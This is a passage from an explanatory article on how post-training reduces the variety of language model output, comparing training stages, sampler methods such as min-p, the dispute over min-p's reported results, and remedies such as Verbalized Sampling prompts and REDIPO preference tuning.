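Supervised fine-tuning removed the most variety in both full lineages. DPO removed much more from the Instruct models than from the Think models, probably because the Think models had little left to lose. The researchers conclude that the training data affects where the loss occurs, since the same sequence of methods gave different patterns.

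The Instruct models in that comparison started their fine-tuning from the Think model, which had already lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity. Their fine-tuning raised diversity from 38 to 62 per cent of the base model's level, so the −38 in the table is the net result of two rounds. This is encouraging evidence for broader data, but no lineage shows what that data would have done to the base model directly.

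The averages also hide large differences between tasks. These are the values of D for the Instruct lineage:

| Task | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.223 | 0.075 | 0.072 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.353 | 0.327 | 0.158 | 0.115 |

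For stories, which matter most to complaints about slop, 78 per cent of the total loss had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning. In the Think lineage, the figure was 88 per cent. But for CNN/DailyMail summaries in the Instruct lineage, DPO caused 71 per cent of the loss. Anyone who tested only the Instruct models on summaries would reasonably have blamed preference tuning, though in the Think lineage nearly all the loss on that task came during supervised fine-tuning.

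*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports a second comparison of training stages, using a diversity measure based on how well a language model predicts each new answer from the earlier ones. On two sets of open-ended prompts, diversity fell after each of three successive stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The researchers had registered these comparisons in advance and matched the answers for length. The result makes it harder to dismiss DPO's contribution as an artifact of one similarity measure.

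To see how much of the lost variety was worth keeping, the Sheffield researchers calculated how much of the drop remained when they counted only correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. The share was 83 per cent for following precise instructions, 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics, 38 per cent on one coding benchmark (MBPP) and less than 10 per cent on another (HumanEval). So post-training mostly removed mistakes on HumanEval, but mostly removed acceptable alternatives on the instruction-following task.

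They couldn't do this for stories. GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, picked the final models' stories over the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, which suggests that many of the base model's stories were poor. Some of the base model's lead in diversity may therefore come from text that drifted off the prompt. But the Vendi score fell from 6.9 effectively different stories out of 16 to about 2.6, and that drop would be harmless only if bad stories accounted for most of it.

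The researchers also tested whether reasoning before answering was responsible for the narrowing. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so that the models answered at once. On the three summarisation tasks, D for the final Think model rose from 0.161 to 0.323, from 0.091 to 0.220 and from 0.092 to 0.167. The quality of the summaries also fell sharply, so the extra variety may not have been useful. On most other tasks, removing the reasoning changed little, which suggests that the narrowing is mainly in the weights. The researchers concluded that removing the reasoning restored no diversity on any task, but the summarisation results don't fully support this.

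The RL-Zero result may not show that reinforcement learning preserves diversity, because those models had barely improved. They solved between 50 and 61 per cent of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for the final Think model. Training that changes accuracy so little might have little effect on diversity too. In the Instruct lineage, where reinforcement learning followed the other stages, it removed 37 per cent of the base model's diversity on the same problems.

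### Does post-training make the style worse?

Slop is a complaint about style as well as variety, and *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) measures style directly. It covers 17 models, four of which Mahapatra trained from scratch. For each of the other 13, Mahapatra generated 1,000 answers to 15 essay prompts and counted 24 features, such as bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into". Mahapatra then divided each count by the feature's frequency in a large collection of text to get an amplification ratio. On average, "In conclusion" appeared at about 50 times its normal rate, and semicolons at 3 per cent of theirs.

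Mahapatra describes this as a collapse in the variety of language, but the method doesn't compare a model's answers with each other, so it measures style rather than output diversity. The comparison text also inflates the ratios, because it contains web pages, books and code, while the models were writing essays. Even human essays contain "in conclusion" more often than web pages do. Mahapatra accepts that this difference in genre is the main source of the extreme ratios.

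The largest figure shows how much these ratios depend on the baseline. The instruct version of OLMo 1B used headings about 2,100 times as often as normal (209,675 per cent of the normal rate). But its baseline was a sample of Dolma, its developer's training collection, in which headings made up only 0.000042 per cent of the text. If the sample was about 30 million tokens long, like the one from the other collection, the Pile, it contained roughly a dozen headings. Headings are about 800 times as common in the Pile, so the same model would have scored about 2.6 times the normal rate against that baseline.

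Mahapatra's most relevant claim is that RLHF doesn't make the style worse. It rests on four pairs of base and instruct models.

| Pair | Base, average ratio | Instruct, average ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that alignment training isn't the cause. But the ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs and didn't rise in the fourth. With 24 features, a few of which have very large values, a test can easily miss a real difference, so a high p-value is not evidence that the models are alike. Headings alone account for more than four-fifths of the OLMo instruct model's average. The Mistral pair also compares a base model from release 0.3 with an instruct model from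 release 0.2.

Even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of RLHF, because each pair compares a base model with an instruct model that had also been through supervised fine-tuning. The prompts were also a problem. A base model may continue a command such as "Discuss the ethical implications of genetic engineering" with a list of further essay questions, which would raise its count of numbered items. The study gives some reason to think that stock phrases are present before post-training, since the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had the highest ratio of any model for "delve into", but it can't settle whether preference tuning adds to them.

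### How much to blame preference tuning

Both the formula and the comparisons by stage support giving preference tuning some of the blame for slop, but it isn't the only cause. In Olmo 3, most of the loss of variety in stories had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, so skipping preference tuning would have prevented only a small part of it. Preference tuning does narrow output further, and in the Instruct lineage it caused most of the loss of variety in news summaries.

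Its indirect share could be larger. Much of the fine-tuning data for the Olmo 3 Instruct models came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with human feedback. If those models had already lost variety, a model trained to imitate them would lose it too, and a comparison by stage would wrongly attribute the loss to supervised fine-tuning. The top-rated examples used for text-davinci-002 raise the same difficulty.

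To separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of preference tuning, a developer could fine-tune one copy of a base model on answers written by many different people and another on a chat model's answers to the same prompts, then apply identical preference tuning to both. If the first copy kept its variety until preference tuning began, the usual complaint about preference tuning would be largely right. If it lost most of its variety during fine-tuning, the more likely cause would be imitation of any fixed set of answers. The developer could also test for slop by counting stock phrases at each stage and comparing the counts with those in human writing of the same genre.

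## How to get varied output from a chat model

Users of a finished chat model can change its prompt and often its sampler, but neither changes what the model has learned. Someone training a model can also change the training data, which does affect what it learns.

### What min-p does

Kalomaze's min-p is a rule for discarding unlikely tokens before the program picks one. The program multiplies the probability of the most likely token by a fraction the user sets, and drops every token whose probability is below the result. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 100 per cent.

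Suppose the fraction is 0.05. If a base model gives its top token a probability of 30 per cent, the cut-off is 1.5 per cent, and as many as 46 other tokens could pass it. If a chat model gives its top token 97 per cent, the cut-off is 4.85 per cent, and no other token can pass because the rest share only 3 per cent. The top token is the only one left whenever its probability is above about 95.2 per cent. This probably happens often in chat models, since Li and colleagues found that tuned models gave their top choice nearly 90 per cent on average.

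Min-p can't restore variety that training has removed, because at a given temperature it only rules out tokens. Without min-p, the chat model in this example would have picked a different token 3 per cent of the time.

Kalomaze designed min-p to fix a different problem. In a Reddit post in November 2023, kalomaze argued that the usual rule, top-p, can keep too many tokens or too few because it always fills a set total of probability. When the probability is split among a few good options, top-p may let in many bad ones to reach the total. But if the total is 80 per cent and the top two tokens have 81 and 19 per cent, top-p drops the second, "despite it being pretty reasonable", while min-p would keep it. So kalomaze is right that min-p allows more diverse choices in cases like this one, but the comparison is with top-p, not plain sampling.

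The post recommends a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. It calls the repetition penalty, a common setting that makes already-used tokens less likely, a "bandaid fix" because it also penalises sensible repetition, such as formatting marks and numbers. The post's evidence for min-p was a comparison of sample outputs, and one reader replied that only blind tests would settle the matter. Developers adopted min-p anyway. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, had it on by default at 0.05, according to *samplers : Min-P sampler implementation*, the change that added kalomaze's method to the program.

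Min-p is most useful at high temperatures, where plain sampling starts to pick nonsense. The order of the two steps matters. If the program applies min-p first, as kalomaze did in the post's comparison, the chat model's 97 per cent token is still the only one left, whatever the temperature. If it applies the temperature first, a token survives when its original probability is at least

p_top · 0.05^T,

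where p_top is the top token's original probability and T is the temperature. At T = 2 the cut-off in the example falls from 4.85 to 0.24 per cent. A second token that started with 2 per cent would survive, and if no others did, the program would pick it about 13 per cent of the time. The temperature has brought that option back, and min-p has kept out the worst of the rest. But the program takes the same risk wherever the model is 97 per cent sure, including places where only one token is right.

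High temperature also has limits as a source of variety. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that chat-tuned models still gave similar answers to open-ended prompts at high temperatures, and that the markers in chat templates made the answers more alike. West and Potts's result with random numbers also suggests this.

### The dispute over min-p's results

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, presented at ICLR 2025) reported that min-p improved both quality and diversity. On school mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.7, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 35 per cent with min-p and 36 per cent with top-p. At 1.5, it scored 18 per cent with min-p and less than 1 per cent with top-p. Min-p prevented a collapse at the higher temperature, but the model still solved only about half as many problems as it did at 0.7.

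On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 24.6 per cent with min-p and 0.5 per cent with top-p at a temperature of 3. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Min-p kept the model's answers readable in that test, but there is no sign that it preserved any knowledge of science.

The evidence on creative writing came mainly from 54 people who rated stories by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 1 to 10. These are the average ratings for quality and diversity at the settings meant to give more variety:

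| Temperature | Plain sampling | Top-p (0.9) | Min-p (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.96 and 7.66 | 7.67 and 7.04 | 8.02 and 7.74 |
| 2 | 7.85 and 7.57 | 7.75 and 7.66 | 7.98 and 7.96 |
| 3 | 6.83 and 7.43 | 7.11 and 7.49 | 7.57 and 7.66 |

The original version of the paper left out the plain-sampling scores, a third of all the ratings. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found the omission and ran twelve separate tests of whether min-p beat the other two samplers. Five were significant. After a correction for the number of tests, only the one comparing quality with plain sampling at a temperature of 3 still favored min-p. The original paper had pooled all the settings into one test, including some with top-p at 0.1, a value that makes almost any model repeat itself.

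Min-p had the higher average in all twelve comparisons, so the critique doesn't show that the samplers are equal. But the comparisons reuse the same raters and the same min-p stories, and each average is based on only three stories, so one lucky set could produce several of these leads. A more useful result for choosing settings is that plain sampling at a temperature of 1 scored within the margin of error of min-p's best results.

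Schaeffer and colleagues also reran the mathematics test on nine models, in base and instruct versions, with 31 temperatures and up to six settings per sampler. When each sampler got the same amount of tuning, min-p was no better than the others. After Nguyen and colleagues pointed out a mistake in the prompt format, a second run put min-p ahead for only two models. These runs are strong evidence against a general advantage in accuracy, but they didn't measure variety. Nguyen and colleagues measured the variety of correct answers to these problems and reported that min-p gave a better trade-off between accuracy and variety than top-p.

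In response to the critique, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings, corrected a top-p score and withdrew a claim that 54,000 software projects used min-p. They also ran a second study with human raters, which they say reinforced their findings. But Schaeffer and colleagues concluded from the new data that min-p was ahead only at settings where it scored lower than it did at other settings. Both sides' data are consistent with min-p limiting the damage from a high temperature, though a user may have little reason to set the temperature that high.

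### Asking for several answers at once

Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that if raters share this tendency, preference tuning will favour conventional answers even when the reward model learns the raters' preferences perfectly.

To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and used a base model's probabilities to measure how typical each answer was. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raised an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 42 to 47 per cent. In four other collections of preference data, the preferred answer was the more typical one 54 to 62 per cent of the time. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of those collections, so not all of this evidence reflects human taste.

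The researchers then add this bias to the reward as α · log π_ref(y), where α is the strength of the raters' liking for typical text. In the exact solution given earlier for reward training, the trained model's probabilities become proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β),

where r_true is the answer's real merit. If two answers are equally good and α is twice β, the exponent is 3, so an answer that started out twice as likely ends up eight times as likely. This would explain how preference tuning can narrow output even among answers of equal merit. The measured values of α (0.57 and 0.65) can't go straight into the formula, though. They apply to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so the correct α for a 100-token answer would be about a hundredth of that.

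The bias also leaves much of the loss unexplained. The researchers measured the diversity of poems from each training stage of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. It fell from 45.4 per cent in the base model to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO. About 71 per cent of that loss came before preference tuning, much as in Olmo 3.

Their remedy, Verbalized Sampling, is a prompt that asks for several answers and a probability for each. A version for fiction might be:

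```
Suggest five openings for a short story about a bear.
Give each one a probability, as if you were sampling
from every opening you might write.
Only include openings with a probability below 0.10.
```

The reasoning is that a model asked for one joke gives its most typical joke, but the most typical response to a request for a range of jokes is a varied set. Lowering the probability limit in the prompt increased the variety further. On poems, stories and jokes, the method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking for one answer at a time. With the Tülu 3 checkpoint from the end of DPO, it kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

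Part of the gain comes simply from asking for a list. Human raters scored the variety of pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list achieved almost the whole improvement. For stories it achieved almost none.

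*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from the probabilities on simple questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all the answers covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities, compared with 77.6 per cent for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Most of that gap seems to come from the placement of the instruction. The original prompt puts it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, and a plain request placed there covered only 76.3 per cent. Putting the request in the user's message is therefore worth trying first.

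The basic version of Verbalized Sampling lowered the quality of individual answers, as plain lists did, though by less in larger models. Two more complex versions avoided this and raised quality in the larger models. One asks the model to think step by step before it lists its answers, and the other asks for further batches in the same conversation. Another chat model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the quality. Five answers also take more time and money than one, and asking for too many at once made them worse. The larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller ones, which is encouraging for current models, but the models tested all date from 2025 or earlier.

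### Changing the training data

Preference tuning can also increase variety if the preferences reward it. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) describe REDIPO, which does this with ordinary DPO. For each of about 5,500 open-ended prompts, they drew 16 answers from a base model and 16 from its instruct version. The instruct model rewrote the base model's answers in its own style but kept their subject. Filters then removed unsafe and low-quality answers.

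Next, REDIPO pairs answers that a reward model scored about equally, and marks the one that differs more from its closest match among all the answers to that prompt as preferred. Comparing the answers before training starts lets REDIPO reward variety, which a standard reward model can't do.

The table shows how many of ten answers to a prompt were meaningfully different, on average.

| Model | Base | Instruct | After REDIPO |
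|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 7.42 |

REDIPO recovered 55 to 72 per cent of the gap between the instruct and base models. When asked to invent a monster for a game about a child lost underground, the Qwen instruct model gave ten versions of a translucent child spirit, with names such as Hollow Echo and Glimmermaw. After REDIPO, it also produced a stone spider and a watcher made of broken glass.

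Llama's score for following precise instructions fell from 74 to 68 per cent, and Qwen's score for conversation fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10. Most other scores hardly changed, and all three models complied with slightly fewer harmful requests. When the researchers chose the preferred answer in each pair at random, nearly all of the gain in Olmo 3 disappeared, so the gain depends on which answers the training rewards rather than on DPO itself.

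An earlier method of this kind did less well in tests by Samuel and colleagues. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) reported 35 per cent more distinct words from a Llama 3.1 model, but they found that the method left the number of different answers unchanged or slightly lower. The two results may be compatible, because a model can use a wider range of words to express the same few ideas.

Supervised fine-tuning can also increase or reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that the direction depends on the model and the data, and that some models start out more varied than their target. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the data directly by fine-tuning models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics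 wrote stories about fewer topics.

This helps to explain their finding about model size. They asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for stories beginning "Once upon a time", and measured how much the characters, places, genres and other features varied. Variety increased with size in base models but decreased in instruct models, probably because larger models fit their fine-tuning data more closely, including its narrow range of subjects. Asking for several stories in one conversation made the stories more varied but didn't close the gap.

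Their remedy separates what a story is about from how the model writes it. During pretraining, each passage follows a few tags for details such as topic, place and names. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write a good answer that fits the tags, but doesn't train it to produce the tags themselves, so it still chooses subjects much as it did in pretraining. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes its own tags, such as Baghdad and a character's name, and then writes a story to match.

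At 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85 per cent of the gap in story variety between the base model and an ordinary fine-tuned one, with almost no change in average benchmark scores. But it has to begin in pretraining, so it cannot help with an existing chat model. Adding tags only during fine-tuning left variety close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that the method works at 70 billion parameters, where the loss of variety was greatest.

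### Which remedy suits which use

For fiction, Verbalized Sampling is the easiest method to try. It probably works best for generating premises or openings, with a separate request to write out the chosen one. It changes plots more than prose. When asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", one model repeatedly wrote about a woman named Elara who had vanished from her side of the bed. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about a friend's email, the death of the last star and a DJ's collapse, but the star story still included the phrase "silent symphony of distant suns". Writers who dislike that kind of phrase may do better with a base model, though they will have to discard many drafts.

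Asking for many answers works best for brainstorming, because a person can skip a bad idea in a second. A plain list may be enough for short items, and a low probability limit is worth adding when the list looks too obvious. A company that runs its own open model and gives each user only one answer has more reason to use REDIPO, which adds variety without making each reply longer.

The clearest evidence that variety is useful in itself comes from synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for training other models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had two chat models write 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each prompting method, then fine-tuned three small models on the problems and a stronger model's solutions. Before this training, the small models' average accuracy was 32.8 per cent. It fell to 30.6 with problems requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3 with plain lists and 37.5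 with the multi-batch version of Verbalized Sampling.

Factual questions with one right answer don't need these remedies. A low temperature is safer, and Samuel and colleagues warn that using REDIPO on factual tasks could encourage answers that are varied but wrong. For factual questions with many right answers, such as a request to name a US state, Verbalized Sampling gave a wider range of answers, nearly all of them still correct.
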